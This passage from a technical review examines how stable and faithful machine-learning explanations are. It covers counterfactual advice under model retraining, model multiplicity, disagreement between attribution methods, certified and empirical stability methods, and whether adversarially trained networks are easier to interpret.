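RobX has no guarantee for these networks, but it did best on every dataset. It moves the advice towards training records around which the model's approval is stable. Its strict setting requires much larger changes than its moderate setting, with almost no gain.

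Robust advice usually requires larger changes from the person, but the size of the changes alone does not explain the results. On HELOC, APΔS recommended smaller changes than the ordinary search, and its advice survived far more often. RNCE also did well under retraining, although its guarantee covered only tiny parameter changes. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to their retraining procedures and warn that other procedures could invalidate much of the same advice.

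A survival rate can also be high even when some recommendations fail on the original model. On a wine dataset, Upadhyay and colleagues' method scored 93.1%, but that figure excludes the 27% of its recommendations that did not work even before the model changed.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

A lender has to choose between competing models even if it never retrains. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) traces the existence of these competing models, called model multiplicity, to choices such as which features to include, noise in the data, and randomness in training. Such models often produce conflicting attributions, according to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), and counterfactuals from one model often fail on another.

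Two models can make the same decision for different reasons. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this decision-basis multiplicity. It compares the top-ranked features of pairs of models that predict the same class for the same input. It cautions that low overlap does not prove that the models use different mechanisms, because attributions are only indirect evidence of how a model works.

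Multiplicity is a particular problem for scientists who use a model to learn about the world. Suppose two genes are always equally active in a set of patients, and a model predicts disease from

w × gene A + (1 − w) × gene B

Every w from 0 to 1 gives the same predictions, so gene A could get none of the credit, all of it, or any share in between. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of one such model would not show which gene is involved in the disease. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) treats it as established that equally accurate models of gene activity disagree about which genes matter.

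Some researchers see multiplicity as a defect to remove because they think the reason a person is refused should not depend on a random seed. One remedy is to combine the models, for example by majority vote, but Jiang and colleagues point out in their survey that advice based on the combined prediction may not work for every model. If three models require incomes of 3.4, 3.5 and 3.9, the first two accept an income of 3.5 and outvote the third, which still refuses it.

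Others treat multiplicity as information to report. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* describes several ways to do this. Model class reliance, proposed by Fisher and colleagues in 2019, gives the lowest and highest importance of a feature across all good models. For gene A, that range would be 0% to 100%. Dong and Rudin's variable importance clouds map the importance of several features together, and would show that the two genes' shares always add up to 100%. A third approach keeps only the statements that hold for every good model. If all of them rank income first but order age and savings differently, it reports only that income outranks both.

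The second view is more convincing for science. If the data cannot separate two genes, choosing or averaging models will not separate them either, and reporting a range makes that clear. But the range depends on how much accuracy the researcher is willing to lose and which types of model they include. It also does not resolve the complaint of an applicant whom one good model would approve and another would refuse. That applicant still needs to know how the deployed model made its decision.

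### Settings that change the advice

Even with a fixed model, an analyst has to choose the settings of the explanation method. Mishra and colleagues note that analysts have few clear guidelines for these choices and no known correct explanation to check them against. Sampling noise, neighbourhood widths and baselines affect attributions, and the settings of a counterfactual search can change its result.

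One such setting is the measure of distance. In the original loan example, the smallest total change is to raise income from 3 to 3.5. If the method minimises straight-line distance instead, the recommended change is to an income of 3.4 and savings of 3.2. Both options score 10, but only the second requires the applicant to save more.

Another is the weight λ on distance. If the method changes only income and minimises

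(2 × income + 3 − 10)² + λ × (income − 3)

the solution is an income of 3.5 − λ/8, for λ up to 4. With λ = 0.4, the method recommends 3.45, which scores 9.9 and leads to another refusal. With λ = 4, it recommends no change at all. Analysts therefore have to check the advice against the model and adjust λ, or aim for a score above the threshold.

### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Most said explanations disagreed if they had different top features, or if the order of those features or the direction of their effects differed. Nearly all thought the scores could not be compared across methods, because the methods measure different things.

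The researchers then compared six methods on tables, text and images, using enough samples that sampling noise should explain little of the disagreement. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of their 11 highest-ranked words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the importance of regions very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.001 across individual pixels.

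On tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients consistently agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. For example, under the lender's original rule, the gradient and SmoothGrad both give (2, 1) for an applicant with an income of 2 and savings of 6, so income ranks first. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero and the gradient multiplied by the input both give (4, 6), so savings rank first. All four are right. The pairs disagree because the first measures how small changes in the inputs affect the score, while the second divides the score among the inputs.

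Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and the gradient multiplied by the input in only 7.0%. In about a third of cases, they cited a method's theory or publication date. In another third, they preferred the explanation that matched their intuition, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

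Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven (50%) relied on personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, and five (36%) had no way to resolve the disagreement. Only two (14%) suggested measuring fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, therefore describes 12 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it, with a setting that controls how much agreement to aim for. This may help if the resulting model is easier to describe. But it changes the model to suit the methods, which could still agree on a misleading explanation.

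### Why agreement is weak evidence

Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence when the methods make the same mistakes. Suppose a model has ten features, and each of two methods correctly identifies the most important one 60% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other nine features, the methods are right about 95% of the time when they agree. If they always make the same errors, they always agree but are still right only 60% of the time, so the second method adds no evidence.

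Many methods share assumptions. LIME and KernelSHAP, for example, both hide parts of the input and fit a simple model to the results, so an error caused by unnatural inputs could affect both. The gradient and SmoothGrad agree exactly on any linear model because of how their formulas are defined.

Attribution methods can all agree and still not answer the user's question. In Bilodeau and colleagues' one-feature example, all complete attribution methods give the same score, but the score does not show whether a higher income would help.

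## How can stable explanations be produced, and what can be guaranteed?

Researchers make explanations more stable by changing the explanation itself, the objective that the explanation method optimises, or the model. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from tests in which researchers disturbed the input or the model and found no large change in the explanation. A certificate is stronger because it proves that no disturbance within stated limits can change the explanation by more than a set amount.

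An empirical test can overstate how stable explanations are if the attack it uses is too weak. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) attacked the gradient explanations of a network that compares graphs of brain connections. An attack designed to change the feature scores as much as possible left 81.1% of the 50 top-ranked features in the top 50, while one designed to swap top-ranked features with lower-ranked ones left only 45.5%.

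### Averaging and filtering explanations

Averaging is an obvious response when several methods disagree about one prediction. For M attributions φ₁ to φ_M, the combined explanation is

φ̄(x) = (φ₁(x) + … + φ_M(x)) / M

and it costs as much computation as running all M methods. When the input changes, the average can't move further than the methods move on average, but it can still be less stable than the best of them. For max(x₁, x₂), the gradient moves by 1.41 between (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), SHAP moves by 0.014, and their average moves by 0.71.

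Averaging different explanation methods can also produce numbers with no clear meaning. Under the lender's rule of 2 × income + savings, an applicant with an income of 2 and savings of 6 has a gradient of (2, 1) and integrated gradients of (4, 6). The average, (3, 3.5), gives neither the effect of an extra unit of each input nor each input's share of the score of 10. Averaging also comes with no guarantee. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) lists an ensemble method that Rieger and Hansen proposed in 2020 among the defences that a more sophisticated attack might still defeat.

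*Is your explanation stable?* filters out unstable features with a statistical test called MeTFA (Median Test for Feature Attribution). The method adds random noise to the input N times and explains each noisy copy, so every feature receives N scores. For a chosen threshold h, it counts how many of a feature's scores exceed h. If the feature's median score were h or less, the chance that k or more of them would exceed h (for k above N/2) would be at most

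[C(N, k) + C(N, k+1) + … + C(N, N)] / 2ᴺ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. With ten copies, this is 5.5% for eight or more scores and 1.1% for nine or more. At the usual 5% level, a feature therefore counts as important only if at least nine of its ten scores exceed h.

MeTFA can also produce a smoothed map. For each feature, it computes a confidence interval for the median score and averages only the scores inside that interval, which discards extreme values that SmoothGrad would include.

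MeTFA takes N times as much computation as the original explanation, although the runs can happen in parallel. With ten copies, it roughly halved the variation of RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the output changes. On one image network, the average standard deviation of RISE's scores fell from 0.116 to about 0.05. But RISE relies on sampling, so some of this gain probably comes from using ten times as many samples. The comparison with SmoothGrad is fairer because both methods used the same noisy copies. There, MeTFA reduced the variation by a further 5–6% with ten copies and 10–11% with 70.

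MeTFA doesn't check whether the original explanation is faithful, so a constant explanation would easily count as stable. The paper's tests used a combined faithfulness score, which is higher when adding a map's top pixels restores the prediction and removing them destroys it. Applying MeTFA lowered this score from 0.401 to 0.374 for RISE but raised it from 0.236 to 0.277 for another method, IGOS. The statistical guarantee is also limited, because it covers the median score under noise that the analyst chose, not the worst case.

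### Fitting an explanation that survives a shift in the data

Some explanations are simple models that imitate a black box. In the earlier example of income and tax, which always rise together, an explanation that uses only income can perfectly match a model that uses only tax. The explanation stops matching the model as soon as the relationship between income and tax changes, for instance under new tax rules.

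Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, address this with a method called ROPE. Instead of fitting the simple model E to the black box B only on the available data, they choose E to

minimise the average over x of [max over δ in Δ of ℓ(E(x + δ), B(x + δ))]

The loss ℓ measures the disagreement between the two models. The set Δ contains the allowed shifts, and it limits both the change in any one feature and the total change across features. If income shifted while tax stayed fixed, the explanation that uses income would disagree with the black box, so ROPE would penalise it.

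This objective rewards faithfulness as well as stability. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that if the average worst-case error is at most ε, then the effects on E and B of changing one feature within the allowed range differ by at most 2ε on average. Ordinary fitting does not guarantee this, as the tax example shows.

Accounting for shifts makes the optimisation problem harder. For linear explanations, each training step solves a small linear program to find the worst shift, using a linear approximation of the loss. For sets of rules, the method tries only a random sample of shifts. Neither search is exhaustive, so the reported gains are empirical.

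In one test, Lakkaraju and colleagues explained a five-layer network's predictions for defendants on bail. They built the explanations with data from one US state, then measured how often the explanations matched the network's predictions in that state and in another.

| Explanation | Match in the first state | Match in the second state | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 | 0.64 | 19% |
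| SHAP | 0.76 | 0.66 | 13% |
| ROPE, one linear model | 0.61 | 0.59 | 3% |
| ROPE, several sets of rules | 0.82 | 0.77 | 6% |

The relative drop is a poor guide by itself. The single linear model has the smallest drop in the table, but even in the second state it matches the network less often than LIME does. The version with several sets of rules has a smaller drop than LIME and a higher match rate, and it also had the highest match rates on the paper's school and health datasets.

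Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested whether explanations recovered the black box's reasons as well as its predictions. They trained a logistic regression on the bail data, treated it as the black box, and built explanations from the shifted data. They could then compare each explanation's coefficients with the true ones. The distance was 2.69 for ROPE's single linear model, 4.28 for SHAP and 4.37 for LIME. In this test, the more stable explanation was also the more faithful one, though still far from exact.

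### Training a model with steadier gradients

Because sharp curvature makes gradients unstable, another remedy is to train the model to be less curved. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed a penalty for this in later work. The training objective becomes

minimise L + λ‖H(x)‖

where L is the usual prediction loss and H(x), the Hessian, contains the rates at which the gradient itself changes. Computing H exactly is so expensive that Chen and colleagues did it only for tables of data. For images, they estimated its size by comparing the gradients at two nearby points, which adds two backward passes (the calculation that produces a gradient) per training step.

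A flatter model can still have an unstable ranking. If two features score 0.30 and 0.29, even a slow drift in the gradient can reverse them. Chen and colleagues' method, R2ET, therefore also rewards a wide gap between the top k features and the rest:

minimise L − λ₁ Σ (φᵢ(x) − φⱼ(x)) + λ₂‖H(x)‖

The sum covers every pair of a top-k feature i and another feature j. R2ET needs about two extra backward passes per step, far fewer than adversarial training that searches for a damaging input over 40 iterations. The table gives the percentage of top-k features that stayed in the top k under the ranking attack, with k = 8 for the first two datasets and 50 for the others.

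| Training | Bank marketing | COMPAS | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Brain graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 |
| Softplus activation | 95.4 | 99.5 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 |
| Curvature penalty only | 78.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 |
| Ranking reward only | 100.0 | 91.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 |
| Both (R2ET) | 80.4 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 |

No single method was best on every dataset. On the bank data, the ranking reward alone kept every top feature in place, while the full method did slightly worse than ordinary training. On the digit data, the curvature penalty accounted for nearly all of the gain. Chen and colleagues suggest using only the ranking reward when there are few features and adding the curvature penalty when there are many.

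They also give a formula for a certificate. If feature i outranks feature j, the order cannot reverse until the input has moved by at least

(φᵢ(x) − φⱼ(x)) / (the fastest rate at which this gap can change nearby)

With a gap of 0.2 and a fastest rate of 10 per unit of distance, the order cannot change for any move shorter than 0.02. Chen and colleagues cite this result to argue that R2ET resists all attacks. But R2ET estimates curvature only around the training inputs, and a certificate requires the fastest rate anywhere in the neighbourhood. The percentages in the table therefore show how the networks performed against one attack and do not prove a bound.

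Retraining doesn't make the gradient less faithful at the input, since it is still the exact gradient of the retrained model. In broader faithfulness tests on six datasets, R2ET improved comprehensiveness on all six compared with ordinary training, but worsened sufficiency on three. These scores also reflect changes in the model, so they don't isolate the quality of the explanation.

The new model may also predict less well. With R2ET on the brain graphs, AUC fell from 0.766 to 0.717. AUC measures how well a model separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. And if a lender has already refused someone, a more stable model trained afterwards can't be used to explain that decision.

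### Proving how far a gradient can move

Wicker and colleagues calculate a range that must contain the gradient for every input in a small region. Their method works in three steps:

1. Replace each input feature with the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε.
2. Pass the lower and upper limits through the network, layer by layer, to find the range of every internal value.
3. Pass these ranges back through the gradient calculation to get a lower and upper limit for each feature's score.

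The gap between the two limits, δᵢ, bounds how much the score of feature i can vary. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1.00, 0.99) with ε = 0.004, the difference x₁ − x₂ is between 0.002 and 0.018, so x₁ is always larger and the gradient stays (1, 0). With ε = 0.01, the difference ranges from −0.01 to 0.03, so each score could be anything from 0 to 1.

The second result is correct but loose. Because the method tracks each score separately, its limits allow gradients of (0, 0) and (1, 1), which this function never has. In a deep network, this looseness builds up from layer to layer, so a bound can be too wide to be useful even when the explanation is stable.

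The calculation itself is cheap, at about the cost of four forward passes through the network. But ordinary networks rarely give useful bounds, so Wicker and colleagues add the total width to the training objective:

minimise L + α(δ₁ + … + δₙ)

In the image tests, only networks trained this way received useful certificates. An ordinary network for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays withstood the attacks tried on it but could not be certified.

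These networks are small by current standards. One network for handwritten digits had two layers of 128 neurons, and another had four convolutional layers. The colour images of skin conditions had 2,352 input values. Accuracy fell by about 5% on the skin images and 3% on the X-rays. On the digits, it fell by about 2% for every 0.01 increase in the training ε.

The same method can put intervals around the model's weights. Wicker and colleagues certified medical-image networks against targeted attacks that change each weight by up to 2.5%. The guarantee covers deliberate tampering or a slight update, but not retraining from scratch.

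This kind of certificate also limits how unfaithful a gradient explanation can be. If the gradient of the output varies by at most δᵢ for each feature i within the region, then using it to predict how the output changes there gives an error of at most the sum of δᵢ times the size of the change in feature i. With δ = 0.1 for two features and a change of 0.01 in each, the error is at most 0.002. However, the guarantee holds only within the region, and training for narrow bounds makes the network more linear. In the extreme case, Wicker and colleagues obtained a fully linear classifier, whose gradients are perfectly stable and faithful but which cannot represent curved patterns in the data.

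### Estimating whether a prediction holds

A certificate for a large network is easier to obtain if it covers predictions rather than scores. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* starts from an explanation that selects some features, such as the top 25%, and hides the rest. In one example, LIME selected parts of a photograph that led a network to predict "loggerhead sea turtle". Revealing three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

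The paper defines the stability rate τᵣ as the probability that the prediction stays the same when up to r hidden features are revealed. Every set of up to r hidden features, including the empty set, is equally likely. The paper calls this "soft stability", while "hard stability" requires the prediction to stay the same for every such set, so τᵣ = 1.

An analyst can estimate τᵣ by drawing N sets at random, running the model on each, and recording the share of runs that keep the prediction. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, gives the number of runs needed. To be within e of the true rate with a probability of at least 1 − d, it is enough to have

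N ≥ ln(2/d) / (2e²)

For an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 90%, the required number of runs is ln(20) / 0.02 = 149.8, rounded up to 150, which is the number used in the experiments. Reducing the error to 0.05 and raising the confidence to 95% takes 738 runs. The number doesn't depend on the model's size or the number of features, so the method works for any model that the analyst can run that many times.

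The paper also offers a test of hard stability that takes less computation. If 22 random additions all preserve the prediction, the analyst can be 90% confident that at most 10% of possible additions change it. This doesn't prove hard stability. If an explanation selects 49 of an image's 196 patches, for example, there are 10,879 ways to reveal up to two more, and more than 1,000 of them could change the prediction without violating the guarantee.

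The experiments covered 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,653 short texts from Twitter datasets. Each explanation kept the top quarter of the features. For the image networks, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, and every attribution method did better than random selection. For RoBERTa, a language model, the methods were hard to tell apart.

An earlier method, MuS, gives a certificate without sampling error, but the certificate applies to an averaged model instead of the original. The averaged model combines the original's predictions over many copies of the input, each of which keeps each feature with probability λ. The guarantee can cover at most 1/(2λ) additional features, so the limit is two when λ = 0.25. Lower values of λ extend the guarantee but make the averaged model less accurate. The sampling method gave useful estimates for much larger numbers of added features, and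 it needs no change to the model.

Soft stability is a property of the prediction and does not bound how much the attribution can change. LIME could select completely different patches for two almost identical photographs, and both selections could have a stability rate of 1.

A high stability rate also doesn't mean that the selected features explain the original prediction. In the earlier lending example, the score is 0.6 max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4x₃, where x₁ and x₂ are alternative proofs of income and x₃ is a clean payment record. Suppose the lender approves scores of at least 0.9. An applicant with all three features scores 1 and is approved. The table shows the stability rate when at most one more feature is revealed.

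| Features shown | Decision | Additions that keep the decision | Stability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Refuse | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| x₁ | Refuse | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| x₁ and x₃ | Approve | 2 of 2 | 1 |

The empty explanation is perfectly stable, but it leads to the wrong decision. The definition allows this because it compares each new prediction with the prediction for the selected features, not the prediction for the full input. An analyst who also wants faithfulness must separately check that the selected features reproduce the original decision.

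### Sets of features proved sufficient

Logic-based methods look for a set of features and prove that, as long as those features stay fixed, the prediction will not change even if every other feature changes by up to ε. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which considers the features one at a time. At each step, a program called a verifier checks whether the prediction could change if the current feature varied together with all those already found to be unnecessary. If the verifier proves that the prediction could not change, the current feature is unnecessary too. If it finds a case where the prediction changes, the feature becomes part of the explanation.

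In the lender's model, suppose each feature can change from 1 to 0. Without x₁, the applicant still has x₂ and gets approval, so x₁ is unnecessary. Removing x₂ as well would lower the score to 0.4, and removing x₃ would lower it to 0.6, so the explanation is {x₂, x₃}. While these two stay fixed, changing x₁ is guaranteed not to reverse the approval.

For neural networks, such proofs can take exponentially long, so verifiers stop after a time limit. The usual procedure then adds the unresolved feature to the explanation to be safe, so on a large network the explanation can include most of the image. De Palma and colleagues instead label these features "unknown" to separate them from features that the verifier has shown can change the prediction.

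De Palma and colleagues also speed up the search by testing features in batches and reusing work from earlier checks. Earlier methods that looked for the smallest possible explanations struggled when networks had more than tens of non-linear units or inputs had more than a few features. De Palma and colleagues explain a digit classifier with about 230,000 such units. In their example, the usual explanation covers much of the image, while the pixels shown to matter form a small group that points to a change from one digit to another. The network came from research on training models that are easier to verify, so the result may not carry over to an ordinary network of the same size.

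*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces the computation needed by first explaining a simplified network. Its construction ensures that any set of input features sufficient for the simplified network is also sufficient for the original. That set may be larger than necessary, so the method gradually restores detail to the network and shrinks the explanation. The paper still describes scalability as a major challenge.

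These explanations offer the strongest guarantee of faithfulness here because their claim about the model is proved. But the claim covers only changes up to ε, and it doesn't show that the explanation is stable or unique. If the procedure had started with x₂ in the lender's model, it would have found x₂ unnecessary and returned {x₁, x₃}. Two analysts could therefore give the same applicant different reasons for the same approval, each with a proof. Fixing the order of the features would make their answers agree, but the choice of order would still be arbitrary.

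## Are robust models easier to interpret?

Some researchers hope that a network whose predictions are hard to disturb will also be easier to interpret. In this second reading of "robust and interpretable", both words describe the model. The main tool is adversarial training, which trains a network to classify inputs correctly even after an attacker has altered them.

### Adversarial training and the features people recognise

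Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training uses the worst loss near each example instead:

minimise over θ the average of [max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y)]

Here y is the correct label and Δ is the set of allowed changes, such as shifting each pixel's brightness by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. At each training step, the computer searches for the change that most increases the loss, usually by taking several small steps along the gradient. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered example.

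*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial dataset to show why this changes what a classifier relies on. Each example has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which matches the correct class 95% of the time. It also has many weak features that are only slightly related to the correct class. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each averaging 0.03 in the direction of the correct class, with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that averages them is right 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who shifts each one by 0.06 in the wrong direction reduces its accuracy to 0.1%. The same attack can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

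Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can be highly accurate both on ordinary examples and under attack on such data. With these numbers, any classifier that is at least 99% accurate on ordinary examples is at most 19% accurate under attack. The robust classifier is less accurate on ordinary examples, but it is much easier to interpret because it depends on one feature instead of 10,000.

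They also hypothesise that, on real images, a network that resists tiny pixel changes should rely more on features that people recognise. They reason that people don't notice such changes, so the network must ignore patterns that people can't see. But a visible feature can still be the wrong one. In the earlier example of a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark, tiny pixel changes would not erase the clearly visible watermark, so an adversarially trained network could still depend on it.

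### What the early studies measured

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used a simpler method than adversarial training. They added a penalty on the size of the loss gradient, so that small changes to the input would have little effect on the loss:

minimise ℓ(f(x), y) + λ‖∇ₓℓ(f(x), y)‖²

The researchers then altered images until each network predicted a chosen wrong digit, and asked 11 people which digit they saw. People named the chosen digit as the most plausible one in 16.4% of the handwritten images made to fool the penalised network, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary network. For photographs of house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. So the penalised network's mistakes were more like human ones. A broader measure of whether a mistake was reasonable also counted images that people couldn't recognise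 as any digit. On that measure, the differences fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07 and 0.08).

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested whether altered images were convincing, but did not test whether explanations were. They judged the gradients by eye and wrote that they could not make quantitative claims about them. The penalised networks' gradients looked smoother and made more intuitive sense. The adversarially trained networks' gradients looked only slightly better than those of ordinary networks.

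Tsipras and colleagues saw a larger effect. In their pictures, the gradients of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise. They called these experiments "only exploratory".

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, put a number on the resemblance between an image and its saliency map, which they called alignment:

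alignment(x) = |x · ∇f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

They measured robustness at x as the distance to the nearest input that the network puts in another class. For a linear classifier with the score w·x and a threshold of zero, this distance equals the alignment, so the more robust of two such classifiers necessarily has the gradient that looks more like the input. At x = (3, 4), for example, weights of (1, 0) give 3 for both quantities, while weights of (3, 4) give 5.

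To test this on networks, Etmann and colleagues trained a series of them with gradient penalties of different strengths. Median alignment rose with median robustness on ImageNet, and on handwritten digits it rose and then levelled off. But they found no visible correlation across individual ImageNet photographs, so a network did not tend to have clearer maps for the photographs around which it was more robust. They attribute this to the networks being far from linear.

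Later work found that the effect does not require adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, saw it with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by combining its predictions over noisy copies of the input. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that even weak adversarial training produces sensible-looking gradients, in networks that are about as accurate as ordinary ones but not highly robust. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) distinguishes weak, intermediate and excessive robustness, which differ in how they affect accuracy and the appearance of the gradients.

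### A clear map is not a more faithful one

All these results concern plausibility. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, notes that claims that robust vision models match human perception rest mostly on visualisations. Alignment does not test faithfulness either, because a method that ignored the network and returned the photograph would get the highest score.

For very small changes to the input, an ordinary network's noisy gradient map is just as faithful as a robust network's clear one. The map is noisy because the ordinary network does respond to scattered pixels. Ross and Doshi-Velez similarly warn that smoothing a noisy map may hide a network's sensitivity to the background.

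Robust training could still improve faithfulness for larger changes to the input. Etmann and colleagues conjecture that their penalty made the ImageNet networks more linear, and the closer a network is to linear, the larger the input changes over which its gradient remains accurate. Testing whether faithfulness improves would require a measure such as infidelity, with perturbations of a stated size, rather than a visual comparison.

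### Do robust predictions bring stable explanations?

In theory, robust models aren't necessarily easier to interpret. The rippled line has steady outputs but an unstable gradient, so Tan and Tian's theorem linking the stability of outputs and gradients can't hold for every definition of a robust model.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind R2ET, tested the link in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* They trained several networks on CIFAR-10 using a form of adversarial training with an adjustable strength, α. To attack an explanation, they altered one image so that its attribution map would resemble that of a second image. They measured the squared distance between the two maps before and after the attack, and treated a large distance after it as a sign of robust explanations. The table gives averages over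 22,350 image pairs, with distances in units of 10⁻⁷.

| Strength α | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Distance before the explanation attack | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 79.1% | 0.0% | 10.4 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 75.6% | 23.6% | 16.6 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 69.6% | 31.8% | 17.3 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 60.3% | 34.9% | 18.6 | 11.6 |

Stronger adversarial training made predictions more robust and lowered ordinary accuracy. It also made explanations more robust by this measure, but mainly because the maps of different images were further apart to begin with. The attack removed about 40% of the distance in the ordinary network and 38% in the most robust one, although the absolute reduction was larger in the robust network (7.1 against 4.2). Chen and colleagues notice this and do not attribute the improvement to the more robust predictions.

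They then tried to change explanation robustness separately by adding the term λ‖φ(x + ζ) − φ(x)‖², where ζ is random noise, to another version of adversarial training. A positive λ penalises explanations that change under noise, and a negative λ rewards them.

| Extra term | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Distance before the explanation attack | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 35.1% | 16.9 | 6.9 |
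| Penalises changes in the explanation | 64.9% | 35.3% | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Rewards changes in the explanation | 64.6% | 34.9% | 19.0 | 7.6 |

Accuracy under attack stayed at about 35%, while the final distance varied sixfold. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are not inherently linked.

Oddly, the network trained to keep its explanations steady got the worst score for explanation robustness. Its maps spread over many pixels, so the maps of any two images were already similar before the attack. A constant map would score zero, the worst possible result, even though no attack could change it. The attack reduced the distance between maps by 2.3 with the penalty, 10.0 without the extra term and 11.4 with the reward, so ranking the networks by this reduction reverses the order. The experiment therefore shows that training can change explanations a great deal without changing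 the robustness of predictions, but whether the explanations became more or less stable depends on the measure.

It also doesn't show that adversarial training has no effect on explanations. Adversarial training could change both explanations and the robustness of predictions, even if something else can change one of them alone. All three networks in the second table had adversarial training, so comparing them can't show what happens to explanations when predictions become less robust. The networks in the first table do differ in robustness, but adversarial training also changes many other properties of a network, including its ordinary accuracy.

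The separation was less clear on other data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, one network's accuracy under attack was 74.0% without the penalty and 86.8% with it. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was lower, at 62.9% and 69.9% respectively. An attack can always leave a picture unchanged, so an effective one should never raise accuracy. These results therefore suggest a fault in the attack or the evaluation.

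### Are the mechanisms inside a robust model simpler?

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested whether adversarial training also makes a network's internal workings easier to recover. Elimadi trained seven copies of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on the same billion tokens in the same order. One copy received ordinary training, and the other six received adversarial training of different strengths. The attacks altered the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, not the words themselves.

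For a fair comparison, the models had to be equally good at a task. One such task was to complete a sentence like "After Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the bag to" with "Anna". All seven models were right at least 99.4% of the time. The main comparison was between the ordinary model, whose loss rose by 1.64 under attack, and the most robust one, whose loss rose by 0.36.

The robust model's internal representations were simpler by two measures. For each model, Elimadi trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal activations as a combination of a few features. The reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model. On the name task, the robust model had 1,196 active features at the relevant words, 26% fewer than the ordinary model's 1,612.

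The third measure was the size of the circuit, meaning the set of internal connections needed to perform the task. Elimadi ranked the model's 32,491 connections by estimated importance and kept the top k. The remaining connections carried values from a version of the sentence with the names swapped. The score was the gap between the logits of the correct and incorrect names:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with all connections swapped) / (full model's score − score with all connections swapped)

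For example, if the full model scores 4 and the fully swapped model scores −4, a circuit that scores 3.2 is 90% faithful. The table gives the smallest tested circuit that reached each level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness required | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

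Which model is simpler to interpret depends on the faithfulness threshold. In the ordinary model, a few hundred connections account for most of the performance on the task, and thousands of others each add a little. The robust model needs more connections to reach 70% faithfulness, but few beyond the first 2,000 add much. The ordinary model is therefore slightly simpler to explain roughly, but the robust model is far simpler to explain nearly completely. Elimadi counts only subsets with at least 85% faithfulness as circuits, which excludes the level at which the ordinary model is simpler.

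The exact ratios are uncertain because Elimadi tested only certain sizes, each roughly double the last. At 95%, the robust model's true figure is above 1,000 and at most 2,000, and the ordinary model's is above 8,000 and at most 16,000, so the ratio could be from about 4 to 16. The direction of the difference is more certain, because it was the same for all four adversarially trained models that passed Elimadi's checks and for another pair trained on different text.

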